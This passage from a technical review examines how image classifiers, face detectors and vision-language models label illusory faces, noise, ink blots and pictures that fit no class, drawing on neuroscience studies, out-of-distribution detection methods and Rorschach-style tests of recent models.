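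In the brain recordings, illusory faces most resembled real faces 165 milliseconds after a picture appeared (a correlation of 0.08). Their resemblance to ordinary objects peaked later, at 255 milliseconds, and was stronger (0.20). The table gives three results for each network. The middle column gives the highest correlation between any layer and a pattern in which illusory faces resemble real faces and differ from objects. For the last column, the researchers retrained the final layers to choose between "face" and "object", then measured the share of the illusory "eyes" that counted towards the answer "face".

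| What the network learned | Peak correlation with brain recordings | Illusory faces resemble real faces | "Eyes" counting towards "face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories and individual people | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Object categories only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Object categories and one "face" class | 0.13 | above 0.11 in all layers but the last | 0.52 |
| Individual people only | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
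| Individual people and one "object" class | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

Training the networks on object categories made them more like the brain recordings. Gupta and Dobs had expected that also training them to tell people apart would improve the match, but it did not. The network in the second row is the most relevant to ImageNet classifiers. It had no face class, yet in all but its last few layers illusory faces resembled real faces more than they resembled objects. The resemblance shrank when the researchers equalised simple properties such as brightness, so part of it came from those properties.

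The main evidence for calling the first network's pareidolia "human-like" is in the last column. The researchers covered one small area of a picture at a time and measured how the answer changed. In the network that had learned both tasks, the eyes contributed much more to "face" than to "object", whereas in the other four they contributed about equally to both, or more to "object". Gupta and Dobs collected no new judgements from people and relied on earlier research that found the eyes especially important. Their method also doesn't show whether the eyes have to be in the right place for the network, because covering an eye removes both the eye and the arrangement it belongs to.

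### Monkey cells that follow the "eyes"

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of parts from that of their arrangement in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*. They recorded from 371 sites in two brain regions of eight macaques. Many sites responded more to faces than to objects, and these "face cells" also tended to respond more to an illusory face than to a similar object without one, such as another pepper or coffee cup.

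The researchers cut each picture into quarters and either shuffled the quarters or showed them one at a time. A hundred people rated the same kinds of picture from 0 ("cannot see a face") to 10 ("easily see a face"). The measure was $d'$, the difference between the average responses to illusory faces and to the similar objects, in standard deviations. The table shows how much of the original $d'$ remained.

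| Picture | Face cells, central region | Face cells, anterior region | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15.4% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes", one at a time | 75% | 78% | 15.5% |

Shuffling the quarters of a picture lowered people's average face rating from 7.2 to 1.8, and to 0.9 among those who said they never rearranged the pieces in their heads. But the cells kept most of their preference when the monkeys saw only an egg yolk or a hole in a belt that had served as an eye. People's ratings of how face-like a picture looked also explained at most about 2% of the variation in the cells' responses.

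Sharma and colleagues next tested whether general object features could explain the cells' preference. They fitted a weighted sum of features from an ImageNet-pretrained network to each site's responses, using only objects with neither a real nor an illusory face. The fitted model predicted how strongly each site would prefer illusory faces, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. It also relied mostly on the eye quarters. However, the network itself had been trained on some faces, because they appear in some of ImageNet's photographs.

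A stronger response to illusory faces therefore does not show that these cells, or the model, are "seeing a face". A preference for small, round, high-contrast parts would produce the same result, because such parts are common in pictures that people find face-like. The same explanation could apply to the retrained readouts of Zhao and colleagues. Turning real faces upside down lowered those networks' accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, which suggests some sensitivity to how the parts are arranged, but the 300 illusory faces would need a similar test with shuffled parts.

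The monkey results don't show whether the mismatch is between cells and perception or between species. Monkeys look longer at illusory faces, but this doesn't settle the question, because they also look at small round things that aren't part of any face, and nobody knows whether they experience the illusion.

### Detectors with one word and the option of silence

Unlike an ImageNet classifier, a face detector has "face" as its only label and can leave an image unlabelled. To test detectors on illusory faces, Hamilton and colleagues searched a large web collection with phrases such as "faces in things" and "accidental faces". One annotator went through the results until there were 5,000 pictures with an illusory face, drew a box around each face, and noted what it most resembled. About half of the faces looked accidental and the rest designed. Because the search relied on such phrases, the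 collection probably favours faces that somebody had already noticed.

The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, before and after further training on different kinds of face. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds the marked faces and falls when it raises false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100%.

| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
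|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Training on animal faces helped the detector find illusory faces more than any blur, noise or other distortion the researchers tried. They suggest that people may see faces in things partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals. They also estimate that animal faces close about half of the performance gap between detectors trained on human faces and those trained on illusory ones. This is right for the ResNet50 version, but the MobileNet version closed only 29% of the gap. The experiment shows that a detector with a broader concept of a face detects more illusory faces, but it is weaker evidence about how pareidolia evolved.

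Hamilton and colleagues also give a simple mathematical reason why people see most illusory faces in pictures of middling complexity. Suppose a face needs four parts, each in its own region, and none of the other parts in the wrong region. If every kind of part turns up at random, $\lambda$ times per region on average, then the right part appears exactly once in a region with probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and the three wrong ones are all absent with probability $e^{-3\lambda}$. For all four regions together this gives

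$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-\lambda} \cdot e^{-3\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

The probability peaks at $\lambda = 1/4$, at about 1 in 14,000. With four times as many parts, it is over 600 times lower, because wrong parts more often spoil the arrangement.

The retrained detectors, when tested on noise of varying detail, showed a peak similar to that of the 14 people in the experiment. So did the Viola–Jones detector, a much older program that compares light and dark rectangles. Because the peak appears in such different systems, it isn't a sign of humanlike vision. It may occur because all of them need several features in the right places to detect a face.

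### When the default answer is "human"

*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used the same collection to test how models label an illusory face when the options include words for it. The options were "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". In the main version of the test, each word came with a short definition, such as "a human face" for "human" and "none of the above" for "other".

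Three of the six models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and reply in text. Two are versions of CLIP. The sixth, ViT-B/16, is an ImageNet classifier. It can't read definitions, so the researchers treated its 1,000 logits as features and assigned each picture to the category whose average logits were most similar to the picture's own.

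On 3,408 faces that the annotator had not marked as human, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" 56% of the time, Qwen2-VL 51% and the larger CLIP 45%. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer even for 45% of the faces marked as animals. RetinaFace detected a face in only about 1% of the whole collection.

To check whether the answer depended on the face, Chen and colleagues made three controls for 400 of the pictures: a piece of background from the same photograph, the face region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the face region's average colour. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers.

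| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column but quite different results in the others. LLaVA-1.5's answer depended on the arrangement, so its "human" is a good candidate for a pareidolia-like label. For Qwen2-VL, "human" was closer to a default class. When asked to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person in every one, and it gave much the same description when given no picture. SmolVLM rarely answered "human", and when it did, the image almost always contained an illusory face.

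The wording of the options could reverse these results. With the five words alone, LLaVA-1.5 labeled 11% of the illusory faces and 17% of the backgrounds "human". With a prompt that mentioned a possible face-like pattern, it answered "human" for at least 96% of every kind of picture, including the plain patches. Once the researchers described "other" in concrete terms, such as a texture that is not a face, both versions of CLIP began answering "human" more often for illusory faces than for any control.

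Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the word "face" from captions in which it usually refers to a person. They support this by showing that CLIP's numerical representation of "a face" is closer to that of "a human face" than to those of the other options. This would explain why LLaVA-1.5 can respond to the arrangement and still choose the wrong kind of face. But an answer counts as wrong if it differs from a single annotator's reading, and another person might see a human face where that annotator saw a cartoon. The three vision-language models are also small and date from 2023 to 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

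ViT-B/16 is the closest test of what ImageNet's own labels retain. It labeled 16% of the human-looking faces "human", compared with 5% of the others, so its scores for classes such as sheepdog and teapot carry a little information about what kind of face people see. But it labeled backgrounds and shuffled tiles "human" slightly more often than it did the intact faces, so that information probably doesn't come from how the features are arranged.

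### "Pareidolic" networks that never had labels

Self-supervised networks learn from photographs without labels. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses "pareidolic" in a special sense unrelated to faces. A vision transformer computes a list of features for each patch of a picture. White noise has no structure that connects neighbouring patches, but the paper calls a network's features pareidolic if a few combinations of them still form a coherent pattern across the patches of white noise, such as a smooth wave from one side to the other.

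To measure how much of the response to noise is always the same, they gave each network eight noise images. Let $R_i$ be the features of all patches for image $i$, after subtracting their average over the patches. Let $\bar{R}_A$ be the mean of the first four responses and $\bar{R}_B$ the mean of the other four. The *pareidolia index* is

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle \bar{R}_A, \bar{R}_B \rangle}{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \lVert R_i \rVert^2}$$

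where the top line multiplies the two means entry by entry and adds up the results. An index of 1 means that the network responds identically to every noise image, and 0 means that nothing recurs.

The index depended on the training task. Four networks trained only to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph scored between 0.08 and 0.24. Twenty others, trained with a *patch-level* task, scored between 0.48 and 0.96. In this task, a network predicts the content of hidden patches, usually from the surrounding patches. Lin and colleagues confirmed the cause by training two networks that differed only in whether they had the patch-level task. Within 10 passes through the training photographs, the one with the task was much more pareidolic in its last layer.

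The fixed pattern affects one method for locating objects without labels, which groups patches with similar features. Using features from the network DINOv3-B, the method drew the same box on 50 different noise images. Weakening the pattern raised the share of real photographs in which the method correctly located an object from 42.5% to 68.1%.

Lin and colleagues compare the pattern to the expectations that lead people to report faces in noise. The comparison is loose, because a person who sees a face in one sample of noise usually sees something else, or nothing, in the next. A response that doesn't change with the noise is more like a default class. Some of the pattern may also encode the position of each image patch, which a transformer needs.

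These networks had no label list, so a fixed response to noise doesn't require one. That weakens any account in which such responses arise only because a classifier must choose among 1,000 words. But it doesn't show that the same pattern makes a classifier answer "doormat", because Lin and colleagues tested no network trained on labels. Their index also leaves out the average over patches, whereas three of the four older networks that labeled noise with words such as "chain mail" compute their logits from an average over positions. A pattern with an average of zero would cancel out there.

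A more direct test would be to freeze the features of a self-supervised network, train only a last layer on the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and then give the network noise. If it also answered "doormat" and "chain mail", that would mean its features had captured the resemblance between noise and woven surfaces without labels, and that training on the labels had only added the names.

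## Pictures that no label fits, and ways for a classifier to decline

The ImageNet list has no correct label for noise, or for a clear photograph of something the list leaves out. *Cautious Deep Learning* gives the example of a 1965 photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston. ImageNet-1k has no label for boxing, and Inception-v4 labeled the photograph "volleyball" with a probability of 38%. Its top five labels were all related to sport and had a combined probability of 78.1%.

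The top label, "volleyball", is wrong for a picture of boxing, but the top five labels together correctly suggest "some kind of sport". Five labels are only 0.5% of the list, so the network must have responded to something that sports photographs share, such as bare limbs or a lit arena. But "volleyball" names a ball that isn't in the picture and leaves out the fight, so nobody could infer boxing from that label alone. "Some kind of sport" would be a correct answer, but the list has no such label either.

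The same network labeled 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock, who dripped and poured paint onto canvas. It gave seven of them a label with a probability above 50%. Those labels were "coil", "ant", "poncho", "spider web" and "rapeseed". These labels share no broader category that would describe a Pollock. They may reflect tangled lines or speckled colour, but the paper doesn't test this. The network was more confident about these seven paintings than about the boxing photograph, where its answer was at least close to the subject.

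### Returning every label that fits, or none

Because a softmax only compares the classes with each other, it can't show that a picture is unlike all of them. *Cautious Deep Learning* therefore drops the comparison and asks how typical the picture is of each class separately:

1. Remove the last layer of a trained network, here one called Xception, so that each picture becomes a list of 2,048 features.
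2. For each class, use only that class's training photographs to estimate how densely they are packed around any given point in this feature space. Call the estimate $\hat p(x \mid k)$ for picture $x$ and class $k$.
3. Calculate the same density for photographs of the class that were not used in the second step, and set a threshold $t_k$ that a share $1 - \alpha$ of them reach. The user chooses $\alpha$.
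4. For a new picture, return every class whose threshold it reaches:

$$C(x) = \{k : \hat p(x \mid k) \ge t_k\}$$

The result is a set of labels. Several labels mean that the picture fits more than one class, as a duck-rabbit might, and an empty set means that it fits none. For a photograph of a barber shop, the method returned "barbershop", "bakery" and other labels at $\alpha = 0.6$, and only "barbershop" at 0.8. If a new photograph comes from the same source as the training photographs, the set contains its correct label with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. This guarantee doesn't apply to an ink blot, which has no correct label.

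The value of $\alpha$ at which the set becomes empty shows how far a picture is from the nearest class. The table lists the reported values for three kinds of picture.

| Pictures | Inception-v4's top label | Set is empty at | Share of any class's own photographs that are more typical of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 noise images | "kite", 8.4% on average | $\alpha = 0.01$ | Over 99% |
| 11 Pollock paintings | Above 50% for seven paintings | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Over 50% |
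| Boxing photograph | "volleyball", 38% | $\alpha = 0.55$ | Over 45% |

The noise images gave the clearest result. None of the 100 reached the threshold of any of the 1,000 classes, even with thresholds that nearly all of a class's own photographs reach. Noise may resemble a doormat more than a teapot, as its usual labels suggest, and still be very far from both.

The boxing photograph, by contrast, seems to have strongly resembled some class by this measure, though the paper doesn't name it. The paper gives 0.55 as the lowest $\alpha$ at which the photograph's set was empty, so at slightly lower values some class presumably still passed. The photograph would then be about as typical of that class as the class's own middling examples.

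The method also declines many pictures that it should accept. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it returned an empty set for 25.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and an average of 2.7 labels per photograph. At 0.7, nine of the first 20 validation photographs got an empty set, including a grey whale and a sea anemone, while a Shetland sheepdog got "Shetland sheepdog", "collie" and "toilet". An empty set for one boxing photograph is therefore weak evidence that the method detected that no label fit, but empty sets for all eleven paintings are much stronger evidence. If each painting had a 25.2% chance of getting an empty set, all eleven would get one about once in four million times, although paintings by one artist are too alike to count as independent trials.

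### Scores for unfamiliar pictures

A simpler way to decline is to report no label when the top probability is below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ImageNet photographs pass. That threshold was 38% for two networks that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined in *In or Out?* (2023). At 38%, Inception-v4's label for the boxing photograph would be borderline, and seven of the Pollock paintings would pass.

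Other scores use the logits before the softmax removes their overall level. One is the largest logit. Another, the *energy score*, is $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The table shows these scores for three pictures from the three-class toy example in the first section.

| Picture | Logits | Top probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a mask on a jigsaw puzzle | 12, 3, 11.9 | 52.5% | 12 | 12.6 |
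| First ink blot | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 2 | 2.4 |
| Last ink blot | −1, −6, −7 | 99.1% | −1 | −1.0 |

The photograph ranks last by top probability and first by the other two scores. With a real network, these scores help only if familiar pictures get higher logits, which ordinary training doesn't require.

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) divided the logits by a large number, often 1,000, before applying the softmax. The top probability then depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, so a close second matters little. They also changed each picture slightly to raise its top probability, which tends to rise more for familiar pictures. For one network trained on small photographs in 100 classes, the share of Gaussian noise images wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 95.4% to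 0.2%. However, they had tuned the method on other images of the same noise, which a user can't do without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will turn up.

A third group of scores uses the features. The *Mahalanobis distance* treats each class as a cloud of points with centre $\mu_k$ and measures how far the picture's features $h$ are from the nearest centre:

$$d(x) = \min_k\,(h - \mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu_k)$$

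The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features usually vary within a class, so a difference counts for less in a direction where photographs of the same class vary a lot. This method resembles the density estimate in *Cautious Deep Learning*, but it models each class with a single smooth distribution.

Detectors that use feature scores do well on photographs but can fail completely on blank pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1k, the detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted all of these plain images as familiar, while the one using the top probability rejected them all. The Mahalanobis detector failed several of the 17 synthetic tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Good results on photographs therefore don't justify trusting a detector with ink blots,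 which are mostly blank card.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this whole approach measures the wrong things. Scores based on probabilities or logits measure uncertainty about which label to choose, and feature scores measure distance from the training photographs, but neither directly measures whether a photograph shows anything on the list. For example, the choice of label is uncertain for a photograph of several listed objects, even though every object has a label. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with photographs of unlisted things, the logit-based scores ranked the photograph of listed objects as more familiar only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

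### Unfamiliar pictures that turn out to be familiar

Testing a detector requires pictures that show no ImageNet object, and these are surprisingly hard to find. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the commonly used collections. In three of the eleven main collections, more than half of the pictures with a clear answer showed an ImageNet object. For instance, a collection of places had a category "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet label. Detectors lost marks for correctly accepting such pictures.

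In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which compares the full collections with Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaned samples. The table's last two columns give the share of supposedly unfamiliar pictures that EVA02-L, the paper's most accurate classifier, accepted as familiar at a threshold that 95% of ImageNet photographs pass.

| Collection | Pictures showing a listed object | Passed, full collection | Passed, cleaned sample |
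|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning reduced the errors in every collection. The figures somewhat overstate detector performance, because each comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that collection. Detectors also reject pictures that have a correct label. The one used on Places must have rejected many, because only 25.3% of the pictures passed, although 59.5% show a listed object.

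Textures is the collection closest to abstract pictures, and the same problem affects one result from it. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores did no better than chance at separating its "striped" pictures from ImageNet photographs. But Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that these pictures often show zebras, which have an ImageNet label, so some of the apparent failures may be correct answers.

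### The hardest cases come from ImageNet itself

Rozumnyi and colleagues built their own test from 2,597 validation photographs that Volkov and colleagues had not assigned to any class. Annotators re-examined them using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. They confirmed that 655 show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, found a listed object in 962, and couldn't settle the other 980. People, too, evidently find it hard to tell when none of 1,000 labels fits. Even if all the unsettled pictures lacked a listed object, pictures without one would make up 3.3% of the validation set, so the 3.8% that Volkov and colleagues reported is probably too high.

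The 655 photographs were much harder for detectors than any of the other collections. Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the best combination still let 64.4% of them pass as familiar. They are difficult because somebody once accepted each of them into ImageNet as an example of a listed class. One shows a fish called a Denison barb under the label "electric ray". *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. Detectors now work very well on pictures far from the training classes, but pictures close to a class activate its features much as real members do.

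The boxing photograph belongs with these near cases, and noise belongs with the far ones. It is unclear which group ink blots belong to, because none of these tests includes them.

### Supplying the missing names

If a missing name is the problem, adding it should help. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with eight networks of the CLIP type. They gave each one the 1,000 ImageNet names and a second list of names from outside ImageNet-1k. The score was the share of the picture's total similarity that went to the ImageNet names:

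$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{listed}} a(x, t)}{\sum_{\text{listed}} a(x, t) + \sum_{\text{extra}} a(x, t)}$$

Here $a(x, t)$ is a positive number that grows with the similarity between picture $x$ and name $t$. A low score means the extra names fit better, so the program gives no ImageNet label.

| Extra names | Unlisted photographs that passed as familiar (average of eight networks) |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% |
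| 5,000 WordNet words, chosen to be unlike the ImageNet names | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the ImageNet classes, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
| The 522 correct names for the test photographs | 13.8% |

Given the right words, these networks' features can evidently distinguish most of the photographs from the listed classes. The last row isn't a usable method, because it requires knowing in advance what the pictures show. Adding more words helps only slightly. When the researchers used every relative that GPT-5.4 had suggested in ten rounds, about 74 per class, the figure rose to 60.9%.

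### A longer list

The full ImageNet collection, often called ImageNet-21k, has 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 classes. A published table of its class names, *imagenet synset to human label map*, includes "boxing, pugilism, fisticuffs", so a classifier with that label could in principle name the Ali photograph correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet-1k often mistake the Galápagos fur seal for a sea lion, and that one of the best detectors classed 98% of the fur seal photographs as familiar. They found that a classifier with the longer list of labels labeled 92% of the photographs "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion".

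Some of the extra names are of little use to a classifier. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021), Ridnik, Noy and colleagues report that some classes have only one to ten pictures. They removed every class with fewer than 500, which left 11,221 classes and 87% of the pictures. The names also overlap. The list has both "chair" and "furniture", and one photograph of a cow is labeled "cow" while another is labeled "animal". With a single softmax, such labels compete for probability even though both are correct. The same would happen with "boxing" and "professional boxing", which are both on the list.

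A classifier with a longer list of labels still has to choose one. With 21,841 labels instead of 1,000, the top label's score must be 10.0 above its tied rivals, rather than 6.9, to reach a probability of 50%, but any lead is still enough to make it the answer. A blot might get a more unusual label with a lower probability.

Changing the output layer can make more difference than adding labels. Ridnik and colleagues also trained networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each label, and gave each picture all the broader labels that apply, so a swan was also labelled "aquatic bird", "bird", "vertebrate" and "animal". Such a network can give every label a low probability, or give "animal" a high probability and every particular animal a low one, which might suit a blot that looks vaguely like an animal. However, the features it learned were less useful for other tasks, so Ridnik and colleagues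 preferred a design with a separate softmax for each of the hierarchy's 11 levels. Each softmax still divides 100% among its own labels.

### Whether the list alone produces pareidolia-like labels

A missing name does cause errors on photographs of definite things, as the fur seals and the 522 correct names indicate. An ink blot has no missing name of that kind, so a classifier may not label it "mask" only because it lacks the right word and cannot answer "none". "Ink blot" would be correct, as CloudSight's answer "Rorschach image" was, but people who know they are looking at an ink blot still see a bat in it.

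Adding a "none" answer changes less than it seems to. Suppose the toy classifier gets a fourth output, "none", with a logit of 4 for the first ink blot, while the other logits stay at 2, 1 and 0:

| | None | Mask | Hook | Jigsaw puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "none" | – | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| With "none" | 83.1% | 11.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% |

The program now declines to name an object in the blot, but "mask" is still 2.7 times as probable as "hook". With a real network the ranking could change, because training it with the extra class would also alter its features.

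A classifier also learns a "none" class from examples, so the class can develop its own typical look. Li and colleagues trained a small network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "neither". The network correctly labeled bottles and cans "neither" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A "none" class trained on photographs of unlisted objects might likewise miss a blot that looks a little like a mask.

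The list therefore explains why a classifier returns a label at all, and sometimes why it returns a neighbouring one, but not why it returns that label over the other 999. For noise there may be little more to explain, since noise is far from every class and many networks give nearly all of it the same default label. For blots, the method in *Cautious Deep Learning* could measure how closely the image resembles the class. An experimenter would raise $\alpha$ gradually from a very small value and note when "mask" drops out of the set. If "mask" stayed in the set until $\alpha = 0.3$ for an intact blot but dropped out at 0.01 once the blot was scrambled, the label would depend on the arrangement and would not be just the best of a thousand bad fits. If it dropped out at 0.01 for both, forced choice would be the better explanation, however high the softmax probability had been.

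## Inkblots, clouds and ambiguous figures described in free language

A program that answers in ordinary words can call an inkblot an inkblot, or say that it looks a little like a mask, because it doesn't have to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Some models use words supplied by the user, while others generate their own.

### Phrases that the user supplies

CLIP takes its words from the user. Its developers at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One part of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a piece of text. In training, CLIP had to work out which caption belonged to which picture, so it learned to give a picture and its caption similar numbers. To classify a picture, the user writes down some phrases, and CLIP compares the picture's numbers $v$ with the numbers $t_k$ for each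 phrase:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos(v,\,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(v,\,t_j)}}$$

The cosine measures similarity and can't exceed 1, and $s$ is a multiplier, about 100 in OpenAI's released models. The formula is the same softmax as before, with phrases in place of classes. Suppose an ink blot has a similarity of 0.25 to "a bat", 0.23 to "a mask" and 0.30 to "an ink blot". The probabilities are calculated from these invented similarities using the formula.

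| Phrases supplied | "a bat" | "a mask" | "an ink blot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 88.1% | 11.9% | – |
| Three | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.2% |

A difference of 0.02 in similarity makes "a bat" 7.4 times as probable as "a mask", but the third phrase gets nearly all the probability when it is added to the list. A report that CLIP labeled a blot "bat" therefore means little without the list of phrases, since the right answer may not have been on it.

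*CHiLS* (2023) explains that CLIP does better when each class name is put in a caption-like phrase, such as "A photo of a dog", because CLIP was trained on captions. "A photo of a bat" would misdescribe an ink blot, so a user could instead supply "an ink blot that looks like a bat". It would take a test to show whether CLIP's scores reflect the difference between resembling a bat and being one.

### Models that write their own answer

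A *generative* vision-language model connects an image network to a language model. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes two common designs. In both, a module converts the image's features into a form the language model can process. One design places the converted features before the user's question, and the other feeds them into the language model's deeper layers. The language model then writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Each step uses another softmax over a fixed vocabulary, so the model still selects from a list, but the list has enough words to describe almost anything, including an abstract image.

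For a model that had learned its task perfectly, the probability of an answer $t$ to a question $q$ about a picture $x$ would split up much as a classifier's logits do:

$$\ln P(t \mid x, q) = \ln P(x \mid t, q) + \ln P(t \mid q) + c$$

The first term on the right measures how well the picture fits the answer. The second measures how probable the answer would be for someone who knew the question but hadn't seen the picture. Researchers call this the *language prior*, and it takes the place of class frequency. In ImageNet-1k, class frequency can shift a logit by at most 0.57. The frequency of phrases varies far more, and if one phrase is a thousand times as common as another, its second term is larger by $\ln 1000$, or 6.9.

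### Norman

In 2018, Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of MIT demonstrated an extreme language prior by training a captioning program, Norman, on captions from a Reddit forum about death. MIT Media Lab's *Norman* compares the program's descriptions of inkblots with those of a standard captioning program trained on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.

For one blot, the standard program wrote "a black and white photo of a small bird" and Norman wrote "man gets pulled into dough machine", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In another report there, the standard program wrote "a close up of a vase with flowers" and Norman described a man shot dead in front of his wife. In an example from Live Science, the standard program described a wedding cake and Norman described a man killed by a speeding driver.

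The standard program's answers also show a prior, though a less lurid one. It captioned one blot "a black and white photo of a red and white umbrella", though a black-and-white photo can't show red. The program evidently used the opening words as a stock phrase, regardless of what followed. Birds, umbrellas, vases and cakes are also among the 80 kinds of object that annotators marked in MSCOCO's photographs.

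Norman is weak evidence. The published examples are few and striking, and MIT's page gives no counts. *Is “NORMAN” the First A.I. Psychopath?* (G9Burkart, 2018) points out that part of the launch was an April Fool's joke. Accounts of the training also conflict. *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman* (Kessler, 2018) reported that the researchers had exposed Norman to images of gruesome deaths, and MIT News also mentions gruesome images, but MIT's page mentions only captions. The report that mentions the dough machine explains that, for ethical reasons, the team used no real pictures of people dying and matched the captions with randomly generated ink blots.

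If that last account is right, the training captions were unrelated to the blots they were paired with. The network's best strategy was then to ignore the blots and produce captions in the same proportions as the training data, a verbal version of Kang and colleagues' optimal constant solution. Norman would show almost only the effect of the language prior. That fits its makers' point about biased training data, but its captions would not show that the network had found anything violent in the shapes.

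### The ten Rorschach cards

Csigó and Cserey (2026), in *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, showed each of the ten Rorschach cards once to three more recent models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with the standard question, "What might it be?" GPT-4o answered, but the other two named nothing definite enough to code until the researchers asked them to respond as a human test-taker and describe what the picture reminded them of.

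| | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the ten cards | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Answers about the whole blot | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Answers with people, faces or human actions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Cards with a costume, mask or other disguise | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The study doesn't count bats, moths or any other named object, so it can't show whether the answers cluster on a few of them. Csigó and Cserey's 2025 preprint of *Human Shadows in Machine Minds* gives "wearing a cloak" and "armored creature" as examples of the theme in the last row, so that row is not a count of masks.

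GPT-4o described people on seven cards, and the researchers coded six of those answers as ritual or sacred scenes, with figures such as a shaman, a sorcerer or a demon. Grok 3 and Gemini each described one such scene, both on Card IV. An ImageNet classifier could not reveal a tendency like this, but each model was run only once, so the pattern could be due to chance. An early answer about a ceremony might also have influenced the later ones.

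All three models described people doing something together on Cards III and VII, where people taking the test also commonly report pairs of human figures. The models may have responded to the shapes as people do. But books and websites have long shown the cards and listed the usual answers, so the models may instead have reproduced answers from their training data. GPT-4o's replies also showed knowledge of the test. Csigó and Cserey acknowledge the problem and recommend using new blots.

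GPT-4o and Grok 3 mostly gave answers about the whole blot. But the researchers had to rely on the models' own accounts of where each thing was, and a model can write that a figure fills the blot without having used the entire outline. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. An ink blot is an unfamiliar shape, so a model may describe it fluently using only a few of its features.

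The second question could also have shaped the answers, because asking what a picture reminds a human test-taker of invites personal memories. Grok 3, for example, mentioned folding painted paper at school. The preprint quotes this question differently, beginning "Behave like a human", so its exact wording is uncertain.

### Newly made blots

New inkblots are a fairer test than familiar ones because no model can have read the usual answers to them. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used image generators to make 13 symmetric blots in the style of the Rorschach cards, and showed ten in each session. They wanted to avoid familiar material because Gemini had recognised a picture from another psychological test, the Thematic Apperception Test, and had given its card number and a common interpretation. But the reply they print also mentions GenPT by name, so Gemini may have had access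 to the researchers' notes or earlier messages. This makes it harder to tell what it had recalled from training.

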